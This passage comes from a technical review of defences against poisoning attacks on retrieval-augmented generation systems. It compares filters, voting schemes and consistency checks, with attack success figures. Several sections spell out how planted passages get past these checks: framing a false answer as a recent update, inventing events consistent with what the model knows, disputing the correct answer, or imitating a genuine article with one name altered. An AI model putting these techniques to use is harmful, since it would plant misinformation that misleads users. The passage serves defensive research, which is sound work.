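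With GPT-4o under the second attack, accuracy also rose, from 49% after the first stage to 83% after both stages. Some of this gain comes from knowledge the model already had, and would appear without any attack. With no poisoned documents in the collection, the full system answered 84% of NQ questions correctly with GPT-4o, compared with 76% for ordinary RAG. This gain depends on questions the model can answer largely from memory, which may be rare when the collection is private or changes quickly.

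Bin Munir and colleagues compared the complete versions of TRIS and TrustRAG on 30 NQ questions with reworded triggers.

| Attack | TRIS, attack success | TrustRAG, attack success | TRIS, accuracy | TrustRAG, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | 27% | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| Reworded question, varied payloads | 33% | 30% | 30% | 27% |

The paper describes every difference as one question, but 27% and 20% of 30 questions are eight and six, so the differences in the first row are two questions. This doesn't affect the paper's conclusion that the test cannot separate the systems, and the paper withdraws any claim that TRIS is better against attackers who adapt in this way.

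With Layer 3 on, TRIS answered only 27% of these questions correctly, compared with 61% in the main 100-question test. The small sample alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Bin Munir and colleagues used a different set of planted passages, and the paper does not say clearly whether they also pinned them to the top. Either way, the main result may not carry over to harsher conditions.

### Newer models

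The TRIS results come from GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model that served as both verifier and answering model. Bin Munir and colleagues report similar trends with Llama-2-7B, also from 2023. A newer model should answer more questions correctly without retrieved documents, and so recognise more falsehoods, but the check also requires it to keep its own answer when a document contradicts it.

Some newer tests use filters that don't draw on the model's knowledge, so they don't show what checking against it changes. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten documents, groups them by embedding and discards the most suspicious group, treating groups as more suspicious when they are large, compact and close to the question. With five PoisonedRAG passages per question and GPT-5 answering, the attack succeeded on 0% of NQ and HotpotQA questions and 6% of MS MARCO questions. But GuardRAG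 only discards groups of at least three documents, so a single planted passage that resembles no other will always get past the filter.

A check against the model's knowledge needs no such group. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, August 2026) tested this situation by planting one passage per question in a system that retrieved five. The tests used 100 questions per dataset, all of which the system had answered correctly without poison. They covered TrustRAG and AstuteRAG, another defence that has the model reconcile the retrieved passages with its own knowledge before it answers. The table gives attack success rates for a passage that simply asserts the false answer, averaged over NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

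| Model | No defence | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 47% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 47% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 50% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 43% | 40% | 42% |

AstuteRAG prevented about five in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on GPT-5.2, but almost none of those on DeepSeek-V4. Across all the datasets and five kinds of planted passage that Zhurekbay and colleagues tried, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 4% to 12% of the time with AstuteRAG, compared with 40% to 99% without a defence. Attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded 31% to 77% of the time with AstuteRAG.

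GPT-5-mini is newer than GPT-4o-mini but benefited far less from the check, so a newer model is not necessarily a better verifier. GPT-5-mini may have been able to answer fewer of the questions on its own, or it may have followed the passage even when it could have answered correctly without it. Asking each model the same questions without documents would help distinguish these explanations. If GPT-5-mini answered most of them correctly, the problem would lie in how it resolves conflicts between its own answer and the passage, and a different prompt might help.

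TrustRAG's weak results contrast sharply with the rates of 1% to 8% that Zhou and colleagues measured on NQ. When an attacker plants only one passage, TrustRAG's first stage has no group to remove, but the second stage is partly meant to handle that case. Zhurekbay and colleagues describe TrustRAG as grouping and filtering passages and do not mention the final self-assessment, so they may have run a simpler version.

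They also scored responses by string matching, so some of AstuteRAG's failures with GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4 may be answers that mentioned the false claim only to reject it. The 9% for GPT-5.2 could be too favorable if the model often refused to answer, but the results omit the accuracy figures that would show this.

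## Can agreement among documents or models serve as the check?

Layer 3 of TRIS has nothing to compare a document with when the verifier doesn't know the answer. An operator can instead compare the retrieved documents with one another, or ask several models the question and see whether they agree. Neither approach requires prior knowledge, but planted documents can also agree and mislead several models at once. How much poison these checks tolerate depends on whether the models read the documents together or separately, and on how many genuine documents contain the answer.

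Take the earlier question about the highest mountain in Africa, and suppose the retriever returns these five documents:

| Rank | Document | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted passage | Mount Kenya |
| 2 | Planted passage | Mount Kenya |
| 3 | Encyclopaedia article | Kilimanjaro |
| 4 | Travel guide | Kilimanjaro |
| 5 | Article about African glaciers | None |

### Three models, one set of documents

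The second and third rings of TriShieldRAG look for agreement within a shared set of documents. Ring 2 gives each document that gets past Ring 1 a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The source value is 1 for sources on the operator's trusted list, 0.5 for unknown sources and 0.1 for documents marked as untrusted. Relevance is the retriever's own score, and it has the smallest weight because attackers write their passages to raise it. Consistency is the share of a document's words that also occur in the other retrieved documents:

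consistency(d) = min(1, (1/|d|) × Σ min(count of w in d, count of w in the others))

The sum runs over the distinct words w in document d, and |d| is the document's length in words. Ring 2 drops documents with a trust score below 0.35 and ranks the rest.

This formula measures shared vocabulary, not agreement about facts. "Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount Kenya" and "Mount Kenya is higher than Kilimanjaro" contain the same words, so the formula would score them as perfectly consistent.

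In the example, suppose three quarters of the words in each planted passage recur elsewhere in the set, compared with half of the words in the encyclopaedia article, and that the planted passages have a relevance of 0.8 and the article 0.7. If the article comes from an unknown source, its trust score is 0.54. A planted passage scores 0.65 if its source is also unknown and 0.47 if the operator has marked it as untrusted. The planted passage therefore ranks above the article unless the operator has marked it as untrusted, and even then its score stays above the threshold.

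Mohanty and colleagues gave their defence this advantage in every test. They marked the planted documents as untrusted and left the genuine ones at 0.5, which gave the genuine documents a trust score advantage of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. They call this labelling unrealistic, because an operator who could label planted documents correctly would already have solved the problem. The labels can also help an attacker. A document from a trusted source scores at least 0.45 whatever it contains, so Ring 2 never drops a false claim added to such a source.

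Ring 3 gives the remaining documents to three models from different companies: Claude, Mistral Small and a small version of Llama 3.2. It accepts an answer if at least two agree. Otherwise it drops the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and uses the result of a second vote, even if the models still disagree.

In the example, all three models read both planted passages. If the passages mislead two of the models, the system answers "Mount Kenya" even when the third model is right. Mohanty and colleagues saw this on several questions. Claude answered correctly or pointed out the conflict, but the two smaller models outvoted it. Weighting the votes made the system retrieve again in these cases, but the final answers did not improve.

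Once the attacker left out the copied question and evaded Ring 1, the other two rings gave no measurable protection. On NQ, the attack success rate was 62% with the full system and 56% without a defence. On HotpotQA, it was 85% with the full system and 86% without a defence.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the system is harmful on NQ and useless on HotpotQA, but the evidence for harm is weaker. Although the NQ rates varied by only one to three points between runs, every run used the same 100 questions, so the variation doesn't show whether the six-point gap would appear on other questions.

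### How much poison the shared check tolerates

Mohanty and colleagues measured the effect of the poison share directly by assembling sets of five documents, of which zero to five were planted. They used 100 NQ questions, the passages that evade Ring 1, and the live panel of three models. Agreement is the average share of the vote that went to the winning answer.

| Planted documents out of five | Attack success rate | Agreement | Questions on which Ring 3 discarded a genuine document |
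|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

With one planted document, the attack succeeds 13% of the time, and a second adds 29 percentage points, the largest increase in the table. The single-document rate may be higher for attacks designed to work with one passage, such as CorruptRAG, which this test did not include.

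Agreement among the models was highest when all five documents were planted (0.96), slightly above its level when none were (0.94), so high agreement cannot distinguish a well-supported answer from a completely poisoned one. From zero to four planted documents, agreement fell as the attack became more successful, as a useful warning signal should. It rose again only when no genuine document remained to cause disagreement. The table therefore doesn't support Mohanty and colleagues' description of agreement as anti-correlated with correctness. Even where agreement falls as attacks succeed, a drop of 0.10 in the average reveals little about any single question.

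Ring 2 also failed at a lower share of poisoned documents than its designers had expected. They had reasoned that genuine documents would have higher consistency scores as long as they were in the majority, so planted documents would overtake them only above a share of 0.5. They then measured the share at which the planted documents' average consistency score overtakes that of the genuine ones.

| Collection | Measured tipping point | Consistency of genuine documents without poison |
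|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.214 | 0.563 |
| HotpotQA | 0.251 | 0.521 |
| MS MARCO | 0.558 | 0.659 |

The prediction failed on NQ and HotpotQA because it was based on the number of documents, whereas the score depends on their words. Passages written to support the same false answer share vocabulary, so two of them can match each other better than three genuine passages that cover different aspects of a subject. The genuine passages in MS MARCO also match one another well because they are web snippets with a lot of shared boilerplate.

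Mohanty and colleagues tried to replace the failed prediction with a formula based on the average word overlap within each group:

tipping point ≈ genuine overlap / (planted overlap + genuine overlap)

Before measuring MS MARCO, they recorded a prediction that its tipping point would be below 0.214, but it was 0.558. With the measured overlaps, the formula gives 0.459 for NQ, 0.417 for HotpotQA and 0.508 for MS MARCO, so they rejected the formula. An operator would have to measure the tipping point for each collection.

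These figures are less precise in practice than they look, because the share of planted documents in a set of five can only be a multiple of 0.2. The tipping point for NQ and HotpotQA is between one and two planted documents. For MS MARCO it is between two and three, as originally predicted.

Even once there are enough planted documents to pass the tipping point, the source labels keep them from immediately rising to the top of the trust ranking. With four planted documents out of five, a planted one ranked first on 32% of NQ questions, 63% of HotpotQA questions and 12% of MS MARCO questions.

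Mohanty and colleagues' explanation for the harm on NQ is doubtful. They argue that the genuine document ends up with the lowest trust, so Ring 3 discards it when the models disagree. But in their own test, Ring 3 discarded no genuine documents when three or more documents were planted, and with four planted, the one genuine document usually ranked first. The harm may have come from the vote itself. The undefended system used only one model, and if that was the strongest of the three, adding two weaker models could have made the answers worse.

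### Answering from each document separately

Models from different companies do not make independent errors if they all read the same planted passages. RobustRAG, the system presented in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), instead has a model answer the question from each document (or small group of documents) separately, then combines the answers. A planted document can corrupt the answer it contributes to, but not the others. Mohanty and colleagues now consider this a sounder basis for a vote than their own panel.

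For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. In the example, the planted passages produce two votes for Mount Kenya, the encyclopaedia article and the travel guide produce two for Kilimanjaro, and the glacier article produces "I don't know". The result is a tie, although three of the five documents are genuine. If the glacier article had also produced a vote for Kilimanjaro, the correct answer would have won three votes to two.

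The vote comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an attacker controls k′ of the k retrieved documents. These push the k′ lowest-ranked genuine documents out of the top-k, and the remaining genuine documents vote. Each planted document can add at most one vote to the runner-up, so the winner cannot change if

winner's votes − runner-up's votes > k′

where both counts include only the genuine documents. In the example, k′ is 2. Three genuine votes for Kilimanjaro give a lead of three, which is enough, while two give a lead of two, which is not.

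This condition doesn't depend on how the planted documents are worded, so the guarantee covers reworded triggers, planted instructions and any other text, even from an attacker who knows every detail of the system. But the useful genuine documents must outnumber the planted ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply if planted passages fill all five places.

Answers in free text are harder to count, because "Kilimanjaro" and "The highest is Mount Kilimanjaro" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG has two ways to combine them. One adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word when it reads each document separately. A planted document can add at most 1 to any word's total, so the same argument about margins applies. The other method works with keywords:

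1. The model answers from each document separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so repetition within an answer adds nothing.
3. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least min(0.2 × n, 3) answers, where n is the number of documents that produced an answer.
4. The model answers the question again from these keywords alone, without seeing the documents.

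With ten answers, a keyword needs two mentions to pass the filter, so a single planted document can't introduce a new keyword. With five answers or fewer, one mention is enough and the filter removes nothing. An operator who retrieves five documents would need a stricter threshold than this default.

To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues list the keywords that planted documents could push over the threshold and have the model answer from every combination. The answer is certified only if all the results are correct. They tested this on 100 questions from each dataset, with ten Google Search results per question, one of which the attacker controls. With two 7-billion-parameter models, certified accuracy was 26% to 36% on NQ. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about news events, it was 31% to 38% with short answers and 69% to 71% with multiple choice. Because accuracy was higher with multiple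 choice, much of the difficulty probably lies in combining free text.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds for any text an attacker could write, so accuracy against a particular attack is usually higher. On NQ, with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten, RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from 37–38% to 5–12% and raised accuracy from 33–41% to 51–64%. When the attacker controlled five of the ten documents, certified accuracy fell to zero.

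### Finding the documents that contradict each other

A method that combines answers through keywords can lose information, especially when the answer is long. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep the isolated answers but use them only to choose which documents the model should read together. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers from each document separately, and the system removes documents that produce "I don't know".
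2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text contradicts another, compares every pair of answers. The system builds a graph with a point for each document and a line between any two whose answers conflict.
3. It finds the largest group of documents with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. If several groups are equally large, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.
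4. The model answers from the chosen documents.

In the example, the glacier article drops out at the first step. Each planted passage then conflicts with both the encyclopaedia article and the travel guide, so there are two groups of two. The planted passages hold ranks 1 and 2, so the system chooses them and answers "Mount Kenya". A third document naming Kilimanjaro would have reversed the result.

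Shen and colleagues designed the tie-break for web search, where search companies have spent decades making the top results hard to manipulate. A retriever that ranks documents only by similarity lacks that protection. When Bin Munir and colleagues tested on NQ without a defense, a planted passage ranked first for every question.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the contradiction detector is. With a perfect detector, the chosen group contains exactly the genuine documents whenever fewer than half are planted. With an imperfect one, the proof holds only if at most a fifth are planted and the detector's error rates are low. For example, if eight of ten documents are genuine, the detector must report a false contradiction in fewer than one in 16 pairs of genuine answers. Under these conditions, the chance of choosing any planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents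 grows.

This result applies to large sets, so Shen and colleagues also simulated small ones. Even when the detector missed 20% or 40% of the real contradictions, planted documents almost never entered the chosen group until they made up about 3 of 10 documents, or 7 of 20.

Both the proof and the simulation assume that the detector's errors are independent. That is doubtful, because if a planted answer is worded so that the detector misses its conflict with one correct answer, the detector will probably also miss its conflict with similar correct answers.

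The table gives accuracy on 100 RealtimeQA questions with GPT-4o-mini and ten retrieved documents, at most one of which contained a planted false fact.

| Position of the planted document | No defence | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None planted | 77% | 71% | 76% |
| First | 45% | 67% | 70% |
| Tenth | 55% | 68% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG's accuracy fell by six points when the planted document ranked first and did not fall when it ranked last. On NQ, the poison did less damage even without a defence. A top-ranked planted document lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 58.6% with no defence, and from 66.0% to 64.2% with ReliabilityRAG.

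For larger sets of documents, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random samples of two documents each, favouring higher ranks, and look for contradictions among the 20 answers. In a test on Mistral-7B with 50 documents, one of which contained a planted instruction, the attack succeeded about 22% of the time when that document ranked first and about 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG did better when the planted document ranked first because it gives no extra weight to higher-ranked documents.

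Shen and colleagues also tested planted instructions in the four lowest-ranked of ten documents. Accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52% with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. Before this test, however, they replaced every document that lacked the answer with a rephrased copy of one that contained it. In the original search results, only 26% of the documents for RealtimeQA and 31% of those for NQ contained the correct answer. In a typical set of ten, three planted documents could therefore equal in number the genuine ones that answer the question. The limits of one half and one fifth apply only to documents that produce a relevant answer, so an operator who counts all ten would overestimate the protection.

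### Adding the model's own knowledge

When the documents are evenly split, a model that knows the answer can break the tie. Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, combine the two kinds of evidence in a conflict filter, which runs after retrieval. A language model first extracts three things from each document: the people, places and other entities it mentions, its apparent purpose, and the relations it states between the entities. The filter then makes three comparisons:

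- It compares the entities with the model's own knowledge to check the facts.
- It compares the purpose with the question to check relevance.
- It compares the relations across documents to find contradictions and omissions.

In the example, the filter might remove the glacier article because its purpose doesn't match the question. The planted passages contradict the encyclopaedia article and the travel guide, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which pair is wrong. A model can remove the planted pair if its training covered Kilimanjaro, but otherwise it has two claims with equal support.

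An earlier stage of SeCon-RAG screens the collection before retrieval. It removes a document only if a clustering test and a comparison with a few hand-picked correct documents both flag it, which should protect genuine documents that fail only one test. Si and colleagues describe removing documents unusually close to the centre of a cluster, but their formula selects those further away, so anyone rebuilding this stage would need to check the formula.

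They report that the complete system outperforms earlier defences on NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO with five models. On private or recent subjects, however, the model's own knowledge helps the conflict filter less, so the filter depends more on the balance of clean and poisoned documents. Layer 3 of TRIS has the same limitation.

### Why the TRIS check helped and the TriShieldRAG check did not

Adding a language-model check roughly halved the attack success rate in TRIS but did not help in TriShieldRAG. Attackers had removed the copied question in both cases, but the checks ran under very different conditions.

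| | TRIS, Layer 3 | TriShieldRAG, Rings 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system compares | Each document's claim with the verifier's own answer | Words across documents, then three models' answers |
| How the models read documents | One at a time | Together |
| Documents retrieved | 50 | 5 |
| Highest possible poison share with five planted | 10% | 100% |
| Attack success on NQ without the check | 32% | 56% |
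| Attack success on NQ with the check | 15% | 62% |

The 32% for TRIS already includes the effect of its first two layers, while the 56% for TriShieldRAG is the rate without any defence.

The results for five documents fit the original PoisonedRAG experiments, in which payloads without the question took about half of the top five places on NQ and nearly all on HotpotQA. If the shares were similar in the TriShieldRAG test, which used a different retriever, the planted documents on NQ were well past the tipping point. On HotpotQA, there would usually have been no genuine document left, so comparing the documents could not have exposed the false answer.

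TRIS's failure with only five retrieved documents seems to support the same explanation. The table shows the results Bin Munir and colleagues measured at each retrieval depth, with ranges across different numbers of Layer 1 clusters.

| Documents retrieved | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy with poison present |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85–93% | 9–17% |
| 10 | 3–4% | 61–69% |
| 20 | 3–4% | 71–72% |
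| 50 | 3–4% | 75–78% |

The overlap filter may partly explain the sudden improvement between five documents and ten. The sweep appears to have used the standard attack with copied questions, which the filter catches one document at a time. With five documents, the filter may remove everything, which triggers the fallback to the unfiltered set. With ten, it can remove five planted passages and leave five genuine ones. A lower poison share cannot be the whole reason for the improvement, because five planted passages still make up half of a set of ten.

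This explains the failure better than unreliable clustering, which Bin Munir and colleagues blame. The overlap filter should have removed the copied questions from whichever group the clustering kept. Few of the genuine documents retrieved at this depth would have helped anyway. Even without poison, recall (the share of known relevant passages that the retriever finds) was only 0.18 in the top five, compared with 0.68 in the top 50.

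The earlier test, with up to 20 planted passages among 50 documents, had a similar result. Twenty passages are 40% of the set, well above the point at which Ring 2 fails on NQ, but they did not overwhelm TRIS, and clean accuracy with poison present stayed between 44% and 48%. This test also appears to have used copied questions, so it doesn't show how well Layer 3 would work against 20 reworded passages.

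Retrieving more documents does not by itself prevent poisoning. The attack succeeded on 47% of questions in the undefended TRIS system, where two of 50 passages were planted (4%), but on 13% in TriShieldRAG, where one of five was planted (20%). The models and the sets of documents differed, but a likely reason is that most of the 50 documents did not contain the answer. The number of planted documents matters mainly relative to the number of genuine documents that state the correct answer.

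In the experiments, Layer 3 helped with 50 documents, but Rings 2 and 3 did not help with five. Separate reading and greater depth may explain the difference, but the experiments don't establish this, because the systems also used different models and retrievers, and only TRIS compared documents with a model's own answer. Neither team tested Layer 3 on five documents with reworded triggers, or Rings 2 and 3 on 50.

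The model's own answer may matter more than either separate reading or depth, because it lets Layer 3 reject a false claim that every retrieved document repeats. But if all five retrieved documents were planted and Layer 3 rejected them all, the published fallback rule would return them to the answering model.

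## How can a false claim pass a consistency check?

Layer 3 of TRIS keeps a contradictory document if it shows signs of a legitimate update. A system meant to supply recent facts needs some exception of this kind, but an attacker can exploit it by presenting the false answer as a recent change. Attacks that do this, or otherwise argue against the model's answer, still often succeed against several defences, although the results vary widely between models.

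### A real update and a false one

A model whose training data ends in 2024 would give the number of Saturn's known moons as 146. In March 2025, the International Astronomical Union recognised 128 more, for a total of 274. An attacker could write a false report that the union recognised 64 more, for a total of 210. Both the true report and the false one contradict the model's answer, name the same authority, and treat 146 as the previous correct count. Nothing in the model's training favours either one. A verifier will therefore keep both if it accepts updates and drop both if it rejects every contradiction.

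*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured this problem with 1,802 questions about events after the models' training cutoffs. For each question, a language model wrote a true passage and a false one of similar length in the same news style. Without a passage, the tested models answered at most 10% of the questions correctly. Under one prompt, a model could use both the passage and its own knowledge. Under the other, it had to check the passage's reliability, then answer from the passage or abstain.

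| Model | False answer adopted, no check | False answer adopted, check | Correct from true passage, no check | Correct from true passage, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
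| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 56.0% |

Without the check, the models accepted false news about as readily as true news. For every model, the check eliminated more correct answers on true passages than false answers on false passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped giving the false answer to 247 questions but abstained on 243 of them.

This check differs from Layer 3 because the prompt also instructed the model to treat the passage as its main source. On questions about older events, which the models could often answer from their training, that instruction greatly increased errors. For example, it raised o4-mini's adoption of false answers from 34% to 87%. A different prompt, with a warning about misleading passages and an instruction to prioritize the model's own knowledge, recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers lost this way. It can't do the same for new events, because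 the models have almost no correct answers to recover.

### Presenting the false answer as newer

CorruptRAG's single poisoned passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by recent data. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests a fixed wording of this passage and a version that a language model rewrites as ordinary prose. With five passages retrieved and GPT-4o-mini answering, the rewritten version succeeded on 95% to 97% of questions across the three standard datasets, compared with 69% to 83% for a single PoisonedRAG passage.

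The study then tried four defences against the rewritten version. The table gives the attack success rates that remained.

| Defence | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the user's question before searching | 90% | 96% | 79% |
| Tell the model to ignore embedded instructions | 92% | 95% | 89% |
| Remove passages that a model flags as instructions | 92% | 98% | 97% |
| Add five correct passages and retrieve ten | 81% | 74% | 77% |

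The second and third defences target prompt injection, but CorruptRAG's passages contain no explicit instructions to detect. The fourth defence adds correct passages. On NQ, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 95% to 81%. A false passage that describes the other evidence as outdated can still mislead the model when correct passages outnumber it. None of the four defences compares a passage with the model's own knowledge.

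In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the false update a more detailed story. Their passages acknowledge the accepted answer, describe invented events that overturn it, and attribute the new answer to several authorities. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions across three datasets and four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters). Lu and colleagues tested no defences, so these rates don't show whether the story gets past a consistency check.

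They also made retrieval easy because the NQ collection contained at most 127 genuine passages, compared with 2.7 million in the full dataset. The results varied between runs. In the main test, Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer to 88% of NQ questions, but in a later test with the same stated settings, it did so for 71%. ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack was at most 11 points, smaller than this 17-point gap.

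### Avoiding a contradiction

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PURPOSE*, designed their attack for systems that reconcile conflicting evidence before answering. The attacker asks a publicly available model what it regards as settled about the question, then invents a later event that fits those facts but changes the answer. If F is the set of settled facts and e is the invented event, the attack aims to satisfy three conditions:

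- F and e do not contradict each other.
- F and e together imply the false answer.
- e alone rules out the correct answer.

The false report about Saturn meets all three. A total of 146 moons in 2024 does not contradict the recognition of 64 more in 2025, so a verifier that carefully accounts for dates has less basis for rejecting the report than one that only compares 146 with 210.

Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 score how strongly each passage conflicted with the settled facts, from 0 for no conflict to 3 for direct contradiction. PURPOSE passages averaged 1.1 to 1.3 across the datasets, and PoisonedRAG passages averaged 2.6 to 2.9. DeepSeek-V3.2 had also written the PURPOSE passages, so an independent judge would give better evidence.

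They planted one passage per question and tested the defences AstuteRAG, FaithfulRAG and MADAM-RAG. FaithfulRAG checks individual facts in the retrieved text against the model's own knowledge, and MADAM-RAG has several model instances debate the documents. The table averages attack success over three datasets and the four models on which Wang and colleagues also ran CorruptRAG.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | PURPOSE |
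|---|---|---|---|
| AstuteRAG | 9% | 26% | 42% |
| FaithfulRAG | 47% | 64% | 79% |
| MADAM-RAG | 17% | 18% | 36% |

Without a defence, the average success rate on these models was 47% for PoisonedRAG and 75% for PURPOSE. AstuteRAG therefore prevented about four in five of PoisonedRAG's successes but fewer than half of PURPOSE's. This is good evidence that avoiding a contradiction helps an attack get past the check, as well as making the passage more persuasive in general.

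The averages combine very different results from different models. When AstuteRAG used Llama 3.3 70B, PURPOSE succeeded on 69% to 77% of questions, compared with 8% to 23% when it used GPT-5.2. The rates also count an answer as a success if it treats both claims as plausible. With MADAM-RAG, only 20% of answers endorsed PURPOSE's false claim alone.

CorruptRAG was barely more effective than PoisonedRAG against MADAM-RAG. *Architecture Matters* reports the same pattern. When the retriever returned the planted passage, MADAM-RAG's debate produced the attacker's answer 53.2% of the time for a plain contradiction and 51.9% of the time for CorruptRAG.

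### Disputing the model's belief

Besides asserting a false answer, a DenialRAG passage names the correct one, rejects it, and gives a reason why earlier sources might have reported it. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial and kept only the false assertion, the attack's average success rate fell by 17 points. This shows that the denial makes models more likely to give the false answer, but they ran the comparison without a defence, so it doesn't show whether the denial helps the passage pass a consistency check.

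They also tested five defences. The table averages their results over six models and three datasets, with one planted passage per question.

| Defence | Plain false claim | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 74% | 76% |
| Rephrased question | 49% | 71% | 67% |
| InstructRAG (a sceptical prompt) | 30% | 42% | 47% |
| TrustRAG | 50% | 61% | 44% |
| AstuteRAG | 31% | 39% | 47% |
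| RobustRAG | 19% | 20% | 18% |

DenialRAG attacks got past AstuteRAG more often than the plain ones, but they also succeeded more often without it. AstuteRAG prevented between 38% and 47% of the successes for each of the three attacks. The framing here therefore made the attacks stronger but, unlike PURPOSE, not proportionally harder to stop. AstuteRAG's protection again depended on the model, with DenialRAG succeeding 8% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 79% with Mistral-7B.

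All three had about the same success rate against RobustRAG. It processes each document separately, so a passage that explains why the others are wrong can't affect the answers drawn from them.

As before, the string matching that Zhurekbay and colleagues used probably makes these rates too high.

### A genuine article with one name changed

A false passage can also pass without claiming that anything has changed. Bin Munir and colleagues describe a planted passage for a two-step HotpotQA question that imitated a genuine Wikipedia article and differed from it only in the name that determined the answer. The overlap filter let it through because it didn't repeat the question, and the grouping step kept it because its embedding placed it among the genuine articles. The changed name was plausible, so the verifier had only weak grounds for rejecting it.

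Two-step questions make such a change easier to hide. One example is "In which country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" The system must first identify the architect, Jørn Utzon, then find that he was born in Denmark. If an otherwise accurate article named Eero Saarinen as the architect, the system would answer "Finland", where Saarinen was born, even though the article mentioned neither country. A verifier whose own answer is "Denmark" might find no contradiction in the article unless it also checked who the architect was.

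Bin Munir and colleagues say this pattern accounts for most of the 14% attack success rate that remained on HotpotQA, but they present one case and give no count. The case is also odd because its passage did not repeat the question, while the attack behind the 14% opened its passages with the target question or a light paraphrase of it. A breakdown of all 14 failures would show how common imitation was.

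In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, genuine passages with an altered fact usually stayed retrievable and got past a learned scorer, which supports the general concern. The tests did not include a verifier, so they don't show how often a model would detect the altered fact.

### Does each layer add a separate obstacle?

Bin Munir and colleagues argue that a planted passage must meet three constraints at once. It has to rank highly for the question, combine a trigger with a payload without leaving structural marks, and make a claim that is plausible given the model's own knowledge. They argue that these constraints conflict, so the attacker has to search much harder for a passage that meets all three. TRIS has a layer aimed at each constraint.

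How much extra layers of defense help depends on whether they miss the same passages. Suppose each of three layers stops half of the planted passages. If their misses are independent, one passage in eight gets through (0.5³ = 0.125), but if all three miss the same passages, half get through.

The strongest evidence that grouping and the verifier are separate obstacles comes from the earlier test with optimised triggers. Attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time against both together, compared with 57% against grouping alone and about 71% against the verifier alone, although failed verifier calls may have distorted the last figure.

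Other results suggest that an attacker can meet several constraints with one change. Rewording the trigger removed the structural mark, and the poisoned documents still appeared in the top 50 almost as often, so avoiding the overlap filter barely conflicts with ranking highly. Using a different embedding model for grouping made no measurable difference, which weakens the case that the second model adds a constraint of its own. An imitation of a genuine article can meet all the constraints, because the original already ranks well, looks normal and is mostly true.

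The tests also measure how often the layers miss the same passages, but only on passages that the researchers chose. An attacker who knows the defence can use only the kinds of passage that get past every layer. So even if the layers' misses are independent on a fixed test set, the layers may not be independent obstacles to an attacker who adapts.

This is why the two untested levels of attacker knowledge matter. An attacker at level 2 or 3 could always use the level 1 attack, so the 15% success rate measured on NQ with reworded triggers and all three layers is a minimum for them, apart from sampling error. Bin Munir and colleagues accept that grouping becomes a single point of failure once the attacker knows the second embedding model. They suggest rotating embedding models, varying the thresholds at random and using several verifiers, but have not tested any of these.

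Level 3 assumes that the attacker knows the verifier's own answer, but it may require less inside knowledge than its description implies. For a well-known fact, the verifier's answer is usually the correct one, and PURPOSE estimates the surrounding beliefs by querying a public model. Wang and colleagues did not test PURPOSE against TRIS. An overlap filter might catch the published version of PURPOSE because it opens with the question or a paraphrase of it. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG open with an exact copy of the question, which such a filter should catch until the attacker rewords it.

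*RAGSentinel* (2026) presents a filter that removes documents whose internal representations in a language model deviate from those of the majority. The paper reports that the filter kept its advantage under three adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the system. But like voting, the filter is limited by its assumption that most of the retrieved documents are genuine.

### Source records, dates and second opinions

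If a system cannot tell a real update from an invented one by the text alone, it needs evidence from another source. Researchers have measured some possible defenses directly and others only in part.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested source records as a defense, using UK building guidance. Its filter withheld the text of every document missing from an approved list, and clean accuracy did not measurably fall in the configuration used. The filter did not judge content, so it treated a genuine amendment missing from the list the same as a forgery.

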